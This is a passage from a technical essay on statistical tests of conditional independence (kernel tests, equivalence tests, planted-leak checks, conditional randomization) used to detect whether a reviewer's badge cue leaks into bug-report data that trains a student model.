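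The vector $\phi(v)$ lists the features of the code $v$. The conditional mean embedding $\mu_V(z)$ lists the average values of those features among reports of severity $z$, so estimating it amounts to running one regression per feature. Kernel ridge regression does this without computing the features explicitly. It predicts the features of a new report as a weighted sum of the training reports' features. The weights depend on how similar the reports' severities are and on a penalty that keeps the fit smooth.

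Subtracting the embedding leaves a residual for each report, and the residual similarity of two reports is

$$r_V(i,j) = \big\langle \phi(v_i) - \mu_V(z_i),\ \phi(v_j) - \mu_V(z_j) \big\rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying feature by feature and adding up. It is positive if the two reports differ from what their severities predict in the same direction, and negative if they differ in opposite directions. With $r_E(i,j)$ defined in the same way for the cue, the statistic in He and colleagues' form is

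$$\mathrm{KCI}_n = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} k_Z(z_i, z_j)\; r_V(i,j)\; r_E(i,j).$$

The kernel on severity, $k_Z$, gives more weight to pairs of bugs with similar severity. This helps the test detect leaks that cancel across severities, such as the earlier one in which the covariance of style and badge is +0.10 for minor bugs and −0.10 for serious ones. With the plain products $vv'$ and $ee'$ as the other kernels, $r_V \times r_E$ averages 0.01 for two bugs of the same severity and −0.01 for two of different severities. The statistic averages zero if $k_Z$ is 1 for every pair, because these values cancel, but 0.005 if $k_Z$ is 1 for bugs of the same severity and 0 otherwise.

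He and colleagues prove that $V$ and $E$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(Z)\,\big(f(V) - \mathbb{E}[f(V)\mid Z]\big)\big(g(E) - \mathbb{E}[g(E)\mid Z]\big)\Big] = 0$$

for all functions $f$, $g$ and $w$ with finite variance. If the embeddings are exact, the mean of $\mathrm{KCI}_n$ is a sum of squares of such quantities, one for each combination of a feature of $V$, a feature of $E$ and a feature of $Z$. Squares can't cancel, so the sum is zero only if every term is. With kernels as rich as the Gaussian, that happens only when there is no leak.

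The covariance measures correspond to KCI with the shortest possible lists, where the only features are $v$, $e$ and a weight $w(z)$. KCI is then the square of the weighted average covariance. The match isn't quite exact, because the generalised covariance measure keeps the sign of the covariance and divides by its standard deviation. With several coordinates, it also takes the largest value, while KCI adds up the squares.

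### A threshold that assumes perfect regressions

When there is no leak and the embeddings are exact, $n \cdot \mathrm{KCI}_n$ approaches a weighted sum of chi-squared variables (squares of standard normal variables), each shifted to have mean zero. The weights depend on the kernels and the data, so no standard table gives the threshold. Zhang and colleagues either estimated the weights or used a gamma distribution with a matching mean and variance. In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024), Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues found that the gamma approximation gave wrong p-values in a simulation, although they suspected that regression error was the cause.

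They switched to the wild bootstrap, which Lee and Zhang also use. This method assigns each report a random sign and multiplies the term for each pair of reports by both their signs. The random signs remove any consistent direction, so the recomputed values show how large the statistic can get by chance. All three methods produce a threshold for $\mathrm{KCI}_n$ that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

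None of them allows for regression error. In the bounty project, both regressions miss the same jump at severity 7, so the products of their residuals average 0.05 instead of zero. With plain products as kernels for trace length and reputation, and $k_Z$ equal to 1, the statistic settles near $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ as the number of reports grows. The 5% threshold is about $2.84/n$, which falls from 0.0071 for 400 reports to 0.00028 for 10,000. The wild bootstrap doesn't correct for this, because its random signs remove the shared error from the simulated statistics, along with any real dependence.

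In general, let $\Delta_V(z)$ and $\Delta_E(z)$ be the errors in the two estimated embeddings. If the team trains the regressions on separate data and there is no leak, the mean of the statistic is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[k_Z(Z,Z')\,\big\langle \Delta_V(Z), \Delta_V(Z')\big\rangle\,\big\langle \Delta_E(Z), \Delta_E(Z')\big\rangle\Big],$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are the severities of two independent reports. Pogodin and colleagues expect the errors to vary smoothly with severity. At similar severities, they then point in similar directions, which makes all three factors positive.

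Regression error also makes the statistic more variable. Its standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, instead of $1/n$, and the bootstrap doesn't account for this either. He et al. conclude that both the mean above and the quantity behind the extra variance must shrink faster than $1/n$. If the kernels are bounded, the condition on the mean implies the other. For the simple kernels in the bounty example, the condition on the mean is the familiar requirement that the shared error shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

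These conditions are more a guide than a guarantee. He et al. acknowledge that their bound on the bootstrap's error doesn't fall to zero even with perfect regressions. If the skewness of the bootstrap distribution is above about 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

Pogodin and colleagues prove that the wild bootstrap is valid in the limit, but their theorem demands a lot of data. To test on $n$ reports, the team must train the regressions on separate sets that grow faster than

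$$n^{(\beta+p)/(\beta-1)}.$$

Here $\beta$ (at most 2) measures how smooth the embeddings are, and $p$ (between 0 and 1) measures how complex the kernel on $Z$ is. The exponent is always above 2, so a test on 1,000 reports would need more than a million training reports, ignoring constants. The true requirement may be milder, because the proof makes each regression accurate enough on its own, while He and colleagues' conditions involve only the product of the two errors.

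The gap in the 2011 paper's proof also concerns the regressions. Zhang and colleagues claimed that the limiting distribution still holds when ridge regression supplies the embeddings, but their proof sketch relies on a property that holds for the true embeddings and may not hold for estimated ones. Their test also regressed $Z$ on itself, a step that later versions drop. The correct result of that regression is $Z$, but an estimate of it can be badly biased for rare values.

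### What exact embeddings would buy

He and colleagues' simple threshold for known conditional means turns out to be far too high to use. For kernels that never exceed 1, the rule is to raise an alarm when

$$\mathrm{KCI}_n > 32\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n-1}}.$$

At a 5% level with 10,000 reports, this threshold is about 0.55. If one kernel is 1 when two reports have the same coding style and 0 otherwise, a second kernel compares badges in the same way, and $k_Z$ equals 1, then the leak is strongest when half of all reports are in the older style and exactly those reports have badges. KCI is then four times the squared covariance, or $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$, which is less than half the threshold.

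The threshold falls to 0.25 only at about 49,000 reports. If 62.5% of older-style reports and 37.5% of others carry a badge, KCI is about 0.016, and the threshold falls to that value only at about 12.6 million reports. If the means are known, the generalised covariance measure would detect this leak 80% of the time with about 120 reports.

A team that has to estimate the embeddings needs a smoothness assumption, much as it does for binned tests. He et al. point out that shuffling badges among reports of similar severity amounts to estimating the embedding from a report's nearest neighbors. But kernel tests need a weaker assumption. Suppose a crash trace has exactly 100 lines per point of severity. Reports of severity 6.00 have 600 lines and those of severity 6.01 have 601, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, its maximum, and the guarantees for binned tests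 fail. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 50 lines gives the two lengths a similarity of 0.9998, so the embedding hardly changes and the regression can learn it.

### Choosing the kernel on severity

Most earlier work paid little attention to $k_Z$. It reused whichever kernel had predicted $V$ or $E$ best from $Z$. He and colleagues show that this can be a poor choice, because the average badge share may change slowly with severity while the relationship between badge and code changes quickly. In their example, $Z$ is standard normal and

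$$V = \cos(Z) + 0.1\,N_V, \qquad E = \exp(Z) + 0.1\,N_E.$$

The noise terms are standard normal, and their correlation at $Z$ is $\sin(\beta Z)$. Positive values of $Z$ are as common as negative ones, so the covariance averages zero and the generalised covariance measure has nothing to detect. With plain products as the kernels for $V$ and $E$, He and colleagues derive a formula for KCI, which gives these values for $\beta = 3$ when the noise is rescaled to variance 1:

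| Width of the kernel on $Z$ | Average weight of a pair | KCI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |

A wide kernel mixes regions where the correlation is positive with regions where it is negative, and a narrow one gives almost no weight to most pairs. Widening the kernel from 0.3 to 3 reduces the signal by a factor of about 300.

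The team doesn't know the best width in advance. He and colleagues choose it on training data by maximising the ratio of the statistic to its standard deviation, then run the test on separate data. When they simulated the example with $\beta = 3$ and 200 test points, the generalised covariance measure raised few false alarms but failed to detect the leak. Ordinary KCI also often missed the leak, but KCI with the tuned kernel rarely did.

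Choosing the kernel width to maximise power can raise the false-alarm rate when the regressions are trained on too little data. In a simulation with 500 runs, He and colleagues compared regressions trained on 200 points with regressions trained on 1,000. With 1,000 points, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% for every kernel width. With 200, it rose sharply over a range of widths, and maximising power tended to select a width from that range.

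Without a leak, the only consistent pattern in the residuals is what the regressions failed to remove. The kernel that makes dependence most visible will therefore be the one that best reveals the regression errors. Testing on fresh data protects against a kernel that fits chance patterns in the training data, but the regression errors remain because the same imperfect regressions produce the residuals in both data sets. This wouldn't matter in a test of plain independence, because shuffling would set a correct threshold for whatever kernel the team had chosen. The weighted covariance measure with estimated weights has the same trade-off, since its weights can also pick up regression errors.

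In another simulation, He and colleagues varied how closely the two regression errors were related. They used a $Z$ with three independent coordinates, 200 training points, 200 test points, a tuned kernel and 100 runs.

| What depends on which coordinate of $Z$ | False alarms | Missed leaks |
|---|---|---|
| $V$, $E$ and their correlation all depend on the same one | 21% | 0% |
| $V$, $E$ and their correlation each depend on a different one | 10% | 8% |

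When both regressions work on the same coordinate, they tend to make errors in the same places. These shared errors add to the apparent dependence whether or not there is a leak, so the perfect detection rate in the first row is partly an artefact. The 10% false-alarm rate in the second row is weaker evidence of a problem, because a test with a true rate of 5% would raise at least ten false alarms in 100 runs about 3% of the time.

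In the shared case, tuning slightly lowered the false-alarm rate, probably because the tuned kernel ignored the two irrelevant coordinates. In the other case, it raised the rate further when the regressions were undertrained. He and colleagues recommend a version of the statistic that also centers the residual similarities, which averages out some, but not all, of the regression error.

### Putting the effort into one regression

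A team often has more data for one regression than for the other. For example, it might have thousands of old reports with a known severity and badge but no surviving code or trace. The team can't use these reports in the test, but it can use them to improve the regression that predicts the badge. Since the false signal depends on the product of the two regressions' errors, improving the badge regression reduces the false signal even if the regression for the code stays poor.

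CIRCE, an earlier method by Pogodin and colleagues, uses only the badge regression and replaces $r_V(i,j)$ with the plain similarity $k_V(v_i, v_j)$. This works in principle because, if the badge regression is exact, the badge residual averages zero at every severity, and multiplying it by something that depends only on severity keeps that average at zero. But any error in the badge regression multiplies the whole conditional mean of the code's features, whereas in KCI it multiplies only the part of that mean that the other regression missed.

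Pogodin and colleagues' newer test, SplitKCI, brings back the regression for the code but fits it once on each half of its training data. In each pair of reports, one fit makes the prediction for the first report and the other makes it for the second. The random errors of the two fits are independent, so their product averages zero across training sets, though it can still push the statistic up or down for any particular training set. Both fits also still share a systematic error, because ridge regression smooths too much.

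Halving the data makes each fit only slightly worse, because kernel regression improves slowly with more data. In Pogodin and colleagues' bounds on the false signal, a constant is more than 5,000 for KCI but 2 for SplitKCI. They doubt that the large constant is realistic, so the real gain is probably much smaller than these constants suggest.

A simulation compared the three tests, with $Z$ as a random point on a circle and $V$ and $E$ as slightly noisy copies of it. In the version with a leak, $V$ and $E$ shared one of their two noise coordinates. The test set and the training set for $V$ each had 100 points, while the training set for $E$ grew from 100 to 1,000. CIRCE got twice as many test points to make up for the regression it doesn't use.

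SplitKCI's false-alarm rate approached 5% fastest as the extra data was added, while KCI's remained too high. CIRCE reached 5% only with all 1,000 training points, and its rate of missed leaks rose towards 90% as its training set grew. Each coordinate of $Z$ has about 100 times the variance of the noise, and CIRCE leaves that variation in $V$, where it hides the leak. KCI and SplitKCI missed almost no leaks. With only 100 training points, the generalised covariance measure detected leaks just as well as they did in this simulation and kept its false-alarm rate at 5%.

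Kernel tests were more useful when the leak was nonlinear. In a second simulation, the noise in $V$ was the square of a variable that also appeared in $E$, so the two noise terms were dependent but uncorrelated. The generalised covariance measure almost never detected this dependence, while KCI and SplitKCI usually did. SplitKCI's false alarm rate fell to the 5% level only when the training sets for both regressions grew, and KCI raised more false alarms than SplitKCI throughout. Pogodin and colleagues note that the bias behind KCI's false alarms also accounted for part of its higher power.

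The regression for the code also doesn't need a rich kernel, because even a rough fit removes some of the error, and the test can still detect every leak. In a third simulation, Pogodin and colleagues used cross-validation to choose from a wider range of kernels for this regression, including ones that ignore the length of $Z$ and use only its direction. With extra data for the other regression, SplitKCI then reached the 5% level, but KCI didn't.

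Kernel tests still raise too many false alarms when there are many conditioning variables. With 40 variables and 200 test points, none of the tests kept its false-alarm rate at 5%, though they came much closer than the generalised covariance measure. CIRCE did best overall, apparently because it skips predicting $V$ from $Z$, which was much harder than predicting $E$.

Results were better on real data with a single conditioning variable. Pogodin and colleagues tested whether car insurance prices in four American states depended on whether the driver lived in a minority neighborhood, given the driver's risk $Z$. They sorted drivers into 20 risk groups and shuffled the prices within each group, which guarantees that there is no leak. KCI and SplitKCI both raised false alarms close to 5% of the time.

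### Neural networks in place of kernel regression

Kernel methods are slow on large samples. The statistic uses every pair of reports, and the running time of standard kernel ridge regression grows with the cube of the training set's size. If $Z$ includes text or images, a neural network may also predict better. But with any method, the false alarms depend on how accurate the predictions are.

He and colleagues checked this with a neural test that Yi Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The test is effectively KCI with a neural network as the regression. It uses photographs of faces to check whether a region, such as the eyes, helps predict a person's age once the rest of the photograph is known. The network was already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the hidden regions didn't help predict age.

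He and colleagues then trained the same network from scratch. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. Nobody knows whether these photographs contain a real dependence, so the original test may also have missed one. But both tests used the same faces, and only the quality of the regression changed. A team that conditions on the text of a bug report would have the same trouble interpreting its p-values.

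Generative tests use a network to learn the distribution of one variable given $Z$, generate artificial copies of that variable, and compare the real data with the copies. The false-alarm rate is exact if the distribution is known, but here it depends on how good the network's copies are. *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (Nguyen, Duong and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a neural test and compares it with several existing ones. In one simulation, with 1,000 examples and five coordinates each for $V$, $E$ and $Z$, a test based on a generative model, SGMCIT, raised false alarms 91% of the time, compared with 5% for both the generalised covariance measure and a version of KCI with a tuned kernel. All three detected the leak every time, but this means little for SGMCIT because it also raised an alarm in most cases without a leak.

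Nguyen and colleagues also ran tests on measurements of proteins in single cells, a standard benchmark with 50 cases labeled independent and 40 labeled dependent. They left out KCI because it would have taken too long. The precision and recall they report imply these counts, where CDCIT is a test based on a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators:

| Test | False alarms in 50 independent cases | Misses in 40 dependent cases |
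|---|---|---|
| Generalised covariance measure | 4 | 22 |
| CDCIT | 8 | 18 |
| SGMCIT | 12 | 11 |

Nguyen and colleagues set the level at about 0.5% here, which allows an average of about 0.25 false alarms in 50 independent cases. All three tests raised more than that. The two generative tests missed fewer dependent cases than the generalised covariance measure but raised two and three times as many false alarms, so some of the difference may only reflect a greater tendency to raise alarms. Nguyen and colleagues were also promoting a rival test, and results on one set of proteins may not apply to bug reports.

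## Does a test that finds nothing show that nothing leaks?

A test that finds nothing does not show that nothing leaks. On the protein data, the generalised covariance measure found no dependence in 68 of the 90 cases, but 22 of those 68 were labeled dependent. A team that took these results as proof of independence would have been wrong in about a third of those cases. A better test would miss fewer leaks, but to certify that there is no leak, a team needs a limit on how many leaks the test misses.

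### Reversing the hypotheses

A test's level doesn't provide that limit. The permutation test on ten reports misses the leak 78% of the time. A team that gave a leak a 50% chance before the test should therefore still give it about a 45% chance if the test raises no alarm.

The team could reverse the hypotheses by assuming that there is a leak and issuing a certificate only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. At a 5% significance level, it would wrongly certify any leaky project at most 5% of the time.

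This can't work if the certificate claims the leak is exactly zero. Suppose the share of reporters with badges is the same in every coding style in one project, while in a second project the shares differ by one part in a billion. With 10,000 reports, the probability of certification can differ between the two by at most 0.001 percentage points. A team that wrongly certifies the second project at most 5% of the time therefore certifies the first, which has no leak, at most 5.001% of the time.

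So a certificate needs a tolerance, such as "the leak is smaller than this size". Even when the truth is a yes or no and the team knows it for every report, the team can't rule out the largest possible leak without further assumptions.

### A badge that looks like a coin toss

Consider only real reports, so that the true answer is fixed, and suppose half of them come from people with badges. Let the student's view $V$ take $N$ equally likely values. For example, 64 yes-or-no features of the code and trace give $N = 2^{64}$ combinations. Now compare two worlds:

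- In the first world, a fresh coin toss decides for each report whether the reporter has a badge. The code reveals nothing about it.
- In the second world, someone tosses a coin once for each of the $N$ possible values of $V$, before any reports arrive, and writes the results in a table $h$. Each report's badge is then $E = h(V)$, so the code determines the badge completely.

As long as no value of $V$ repeats, every report in the second world uses a new line of the table, and each new line is an independent fair coin toss. The data therefore have the same distribution in both worlds. With $n$ reports, the probability of any repeat is at most $n(n-1)/(2N)$. For any procedure that might issue a certificate,

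$$\Big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{coin}}(\text{certify}) - \mathbb{E}_h \Pr\nolimits_h(\text{certify})\Big| \;\le\; \frac{n(n-1)}{2N} \;\approx\; 2.7 \times 10^{-12}$$

for $n = 10{,}000$ and $N = 2^{64}$. The expectation averages over all possible tables, and at least one table must do as well as the average. If a procedure certifies the first world 90% of the time, it therefore certifies some completely leaking world at least 90% of the time, less about 3 in a trillion. If it wrongly certifies complete leaks at most 5% of the time, it certifies the clean world at most 5% of the time too, plus the same tiny amount. A roll of a twenty-sided die would do as well.

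This happens with almost every table. Two samples of 10,000 reports that share a table will almost never have a value of $V$ in common, so the certification rate barely varies from table to table. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rate differs from the coin-toss rate by more than one percentage point for fewer than one table in a million.

The coin also doesn't have to be fair. If 80% of the lines for real reports say "badge", a student that had learned the table would repeat every mistake the reviewer makes on them.

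The idea behind Shah and Peters' proof is to hide a relationship in detail too fine for the sample to reveal. This argument does the same, but uses fine detail in the student's view instead of the true answer. A permutation test among real reports still keeps its false-alarm rate at 5%, but here it detects the leak only about 5% of the time. Sutherland's exact test for a discrete truth would eventually detect the leak, but only once values of $V$ start to repeat. The team would need about 27 billion reports to expect twenty repeated pairs.

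Bücher and Dette (2024), in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*, prove a closely related result for continuous variables. Chatterjee's coefficient measures dependence on a scale from 0, when the variables are independent, to 1, when the first determines the second. A pair with coefficient 1 can still look independent. For example, if probability is spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, we can cut the diagonal into 100 equal pieces and rearrange them so that each cell of a 10-by-10 grid contains one piece and no two pieces overlap horizontally or vertically. Each cell then holds 1% of the probability, as it would under independence, but the horizontal position still determines the vertical one. Finer grids make the rearranged distribution harder to distinguish from independence.

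Bücher and Dette conclude that if a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient is valid for all continuous variables, its upper end must reach 1 in at least 95% of samples, even when the variables are independent. Such an interval therefore gives no useful upper limit on the dependence. Their proof assumes that the interval's ends vary continuously with the data, except where the data contain ties. It also doesn't rule out intervals that become valid only once the sample reaches a size that depends on the distribution.

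### Why lower bounds are easier

The team can still show that a leak is at least a certain size. Suppose it trains a classifier to guess badges and tests it on 1,000 new real reports, half of them from people with badges. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, then by Hoeffding's inequality its true accuracy is at least 56%, with 95% confidence. The best possible guesser must be at least that accurate. But if the classifier is right only 50% of the time, the best possible guesser might still be right every time.

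*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes the same asymmetry for other properties of a distribution. With enough data, a statistician can state with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks (modes), but not that it has at most three. Ripples too small to show up in a sample can add any number of peaks, whereas removing a large peak would visibly change the data. Donoho therefore considers every distribution that fits the data reasonably well and reports the smallest number of peaks among them.

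Estimating the best possible guesser's error is also hard in general. *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that no estimator of this error has a guaranteed rate of convergence without conditions on the distribution, even if the input is just a whole number. For any rate, however slow, there is a distribution for which the estimator fails to meet that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

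Information theory leads to the same conclusion. The mutual information between code and badge is the uncertainty about the badge minus the uncertainty that remains once the code is known. When half of real reports have badges, the uncertainty about the badge is one bit. If a model predicts badges from the code with an average loss of 0.9 bits, the code carries at least 0.1 bits about the badge. To show that it carries at most 0.1 bits, the team would have to prove that no model could achieve a loss below 0.9 bits.

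McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, make a similar point about lower bounds on entropy, the uncertainty that remains under the best possible model. They write that these bounds "can be viewed as proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", and that nobody should be surprised if such proofs are infeasible.

Their main theorem also limits lower bounds on mutual information. A lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for every distribution will almost never exceed $2\ln n + 5$ nats with $n$ samples, or about 34 bits with 10,000. This limit doesn't matter for a badge, which carries at most one bit. But if the cue were a reporter's entire posting history, the team might be unable to show how large a very large leak was. The proof, like the table argument, relies on the fact that a sample without repeats can't distinguish a huge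 set of values from an even larger one.

### Could any student learn such a leak?

A natural objection is that if nobody can detect a leak, no student can learn it either. A new report uses a line of the table that neither the student nor the team has seen. A student that has seen only the team's 10,000 reports and knows nothing else about the table can therefore only guess the new report's badge, so the reviewer's errors are noise to that student.

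Devroye and Lugosi (1995) discuss a general version of this limit. For every sample size and every learning method, there is a distribution where the input completely determines the label but the method's expected error stays above a fixed constant. The difficult distribution depends on the method, so if the team's classifier fails to predict badges, a different learner might still succeed.

The objection is right if the student has no more data and no more knowledge than the team. In weak-to-strong training, the student may have more of both. The team needs reports with known true answers, which are expensive, while the student needs only the reviewer's verdicts. Suppose $V$ takes ten million equally likely values in real reports. With 1,000 reports, the team has about a 5% chance of seeing any value twice. With 30 million labeled reports, the student would see about 95% of the values and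 could memorize the badge for each.

Prior knowledge can matter even more than data. Anyone who already had the table could confirm the leak with 20 reports, because the chance of 20 correct guesses without a leak is about one in a million. Someone who had narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 tables would need about 30 reports to pick out the right one. A large model trained on public code might be able to narrow them that far. It might recognize programmers by how they format code and link them to public profiles that show which of them have badges, even though the pattern looks like coin tosses to the team.

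*Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth, 2020) proves that, for continuous variables, no valid test of ordinary independence has useful power against every dependence of a given size, at least if that size is small enough. It also proves that for each dependence a given test misses, another valid test designed for that pattern can detect it with a number of samples proportional to $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ measures the size of the dependence.

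A team could limit its claim to one particular student, but a claim about the data has to cover every student that might train on it.

### An upper bound that depends on smoothness

The table works because two nearly identical pieces of code can have unrelated badges. A team can rule this out by assuming that similar pieces of code have similar chances of a badge.

Security researchers use a bound of this kind when an eavesdropper tries to guess which website someone is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) bounds the success of every possible eavesdropper using a classical result of Cover and Hart about the nearest-neighbor rule, which guesses that a new example has the same label as the most similar old one. For two labels, if $R$ is the rule's error and $R^*$ the smallest error that any method could achieve, then with unlimited data

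$$R \le 2R^*(1-R^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R^* \ge \tfrac12\left(1-\sqrt{1-2R}\right).$$

If the rule is wrong 48% of the time, for example, no method can be wrong less than 40% of the time. But the result holds only as the number of reports grows without limit. With 10,000 reports from the table world, the rule would be wrong half the time, and the formula would imply that every method must be wrong that often, even though someone with the table would never be wrong.

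A smoothness assumption with a number in it gives a bound for a finite sample. Let $\eta_i$ be the probability that a real report with the code and trace of report $i$ comes from someone with a badge. The team matches each report with a similar one, without looking at badges, and counts the pairs in which exactly one reporter has a badge. For reports $i$ and $j$, the probability of this is

$$\eta_i(1-\eta_i) + \eta_j(1-\eta_j) + (\eta_i-\eta_j)^2.$$

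The first two terms measure how uncertain the badges are to someone who knows the true probabilities. The last measures how different the partners are, and it is the part that the team has to assume. If $D$ is the average probability of a mismatch and $g^2$ the average squared difference between partners, the best possible guesser is right on at most

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{1-2(D-g^2)}\right)$$

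of the reports. Suppose the team has 10,000 pairs and exactly half are mismatched, as it would expect without a leak. Then $D$ is at least 49.2% with 95% confidence, and the bound depends on $g$ as follows.

| Assumed typical difference between partners, $g$ | Highest possible accuracy of any guesser |
|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | 56% |
| 10 percentage points | 60% |
| 30 percentage points | 72% |
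| 50 percentage points | 86% |
| 71 percentage points | 100% |

The last row is the table world, where partners have opposite badges half the time and the same badge otherwise. The data fit every row equally well, so the certificate is only as trustworthy as the team's reason for choosing one. Even the first row does not rule out a guesser that is right 56% of the time, and the team needs 20,000 real reports with known answers to establish that limit.

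For a continuous truth, Neykov and colleagues' tests are another option because they limit missed leaks as well as false alarms. If the smoothness assumptions hold, a test that raises no alarm supports the claim that the leak is smaller than the critical radius, though the team would still have to work out the constants. Restricting the shape might also work, for example by assuming that the share of badge-holders never falls as traces get longer. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* treats the similar problem of drawing upper and lower limits around an unknown curve, which is usually hopeless without some restriction on the curve.

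Repeated observations can replace smoothness. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that if the probability of each label is known for a sample of $n$ inputs, one can estimate the smallest possible error to within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{8n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 reports and 95% confidence, that is 0.7 percentage points, however irregular the relationship between code and badge.

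The team would rarely know these probabilities, but it could estimate them if many people reported the same crash with the same code and trace. With only a few reporters per crash, the estimate would be biased, making the leak look larger than it is. If ten people report each crash and their badges are fair coin tosses, the more common outcome among the ten covers about 62% of them on average, even though nobody could correctly predict a new reporter's badge more than 50% of the time. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) criticizes the earlier paper's bound on this bias as far too large for realistic numbers of labels per input. Overestimating the leak is at least the safer error for a certificate. But the result would cover only crashes that many people report, and unusual bugs might leak more.

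### Naming the measure and the tolerance

A more modest certificate limits one measure of dependence. For instance, the team might want to show that the correlation between coding style and badge among real reports is between −0.05 and 0.05. If 20% of real reports are in the older style and 80% of all real reports carry a badge, a correlation at either limit means that the percentage of reports with a badge differs by five points between the two styles.

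In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the correlation lies outside a chosen range. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, and gives a certificate only if both reject. At a 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range. Each test can use the full 5% level because the true correlation can't be beyond both ends at once.

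To detect a correlation of $r$ with 80% power at a two-sided 5% level, an ordinary test needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh} r}\right)^2 + 3$$

examples. The table compares this with the number needed for an 80% chance of a certificate at a 5% level.

| Correlation or tolerance | Examples to detect it | Examples to certify, if the true correlation is zero | Examples to certify, if it is half the tolerance |
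|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,100 | 3,400 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 78,000 | 86,000 | 247,000 |

With 3,400 reports, an ordinary test raises an alarm if the estimated correlation is more than about 0.034 from zero. An equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.05 issues a certificate if the estimate is less than about 0.022 from zero. An estimate of 0.03 produces neither an alarm nor a certificate, so the team should report that it doesn't know whether there is a leak. If it had run only the ordinary test, it would have recorded "no leak found".

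The tolerance should depend on how much a leak harms the student. A correlation can be small because the leak affects few reports. Suppose one real report in 10,000 is written in a style whose users never have badges. The correlation between this style and the badge is only about 0.02 in magnitude, but the reviewer rejects every real report in the style, and the student learns to do the same.

Sometimes a loose tolerance is enough. The student needs only more than half of the real reports in a given style to carry a badge, because the majority label is then right. The team can test this by checking 18 real reports in that style and approving the style if at least 13 carry a badge. This test approves a style with a true share of 80% about 87% of the time, and wrongly approves one with a share of 50% or less at most 4.8% of the time. But the team has to name the styles in advance, and an approved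 style may contain a smaller group for which the majority label is wrong.

Engineers who evaluate cryptographic chips face the same problem. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, and an attacker who records the power consumption can sometimes work out the secret key. In a common test, evaluators record the power while the chip encrypts one fixed input many times and random inputs many times, then compare the averages at each instant. Designers often protect a chip by splitting each secret bit into two random bits that agree if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1. If this works as intended, the average power at any one instant is unrelated to the secret, so the chip passes. An attacker who combines the power at two instants can still recover the secret, given enough recordings. A pass therefore rules out only differences in the averages above a certain size.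 Evaluators need a model of how the chip leaks to draw conclusions about all possible attackers.

### Planting leaks on purpose

A team can also measure which leaks its whole procedure would catch, by adding leaks to a copy of its own data:

1. Shuffle the badges among reports with the same true answer. This removes any existing leak and leaves the code and traces as they are.
2. Choose a feature of the code or trace, and reassign some of the badges so that they depend on it to a known degree.
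3. Run the complete procedure, including any training and tuning, and record whether it raises an alarm.
4. Repeat this many times for each kind and strength of leak, including a strength of zero to check the false-alarm rate.

A detection curve plots the alarm rate against the strength of the leak. The curve is easy to calculate for a plain correlation test on the right feature.

| Planted correlation | Detected with 3,100 reports | Detected with 78,000 reports |
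|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 20% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 39% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 80% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.07 | 97% | more than 99.9% |

There is no formula for the curve when the procedure trains a neural network, so the practical way to find it is to plant leaks. If the procedure catches 59 out of 59 independently planted leaks of one kind and strength, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the procedure catches at least 95% of such leaks.

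The curve applies only to the kinds of leaks the team planted. If it planted a random table, the curve would stay at 5% even if the code fully determined the badge. So the choice of leaks matters more than the number of repetitions. Good choices are leaks that could really carry information about reporters to the student, such as a name in a code comment, a time zone in a crash trace or a habit of indenting with tabs. The team should also plant leaks that depend on combinations of features, which some tests miss. It helps if the people who choose the leaks don't tell the people who run the test, who might otherwise tune it to catch just those leaks.

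## What can be guaranteed by design instead of by testing?

A team that chooses which badges the reviewer sees, or how much of each report reaches the student, can rule out some leaks without testing for them. We start with a case where the team doesn't assign the badges but knows each report's odds of getting one.

### Redrawing the badges

Take the project where the share of reporters with badges rises steadily with severity, from 25% to 75%, and suppose the team knows this. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, proposed the conditional randomization test for such cases:

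1. Choose a measure of dependence, such as how accurately a classifier guesses the badge from the code, trace and severity. Compute it on the real data.
2. Draw a new badge for every report from the known odds, and leave everything else unchanged. A report of severity 6.4, for example, gets a badge with probability 57%.
3. Compute the same measure on the redrawn data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $M$ redrawn copies, for example 999.
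5. Calculate the p-value and raise an alarm if it is 5% or less:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real data}}{1 + M}.$$

If 12 of the 999 copies score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 1.3%.

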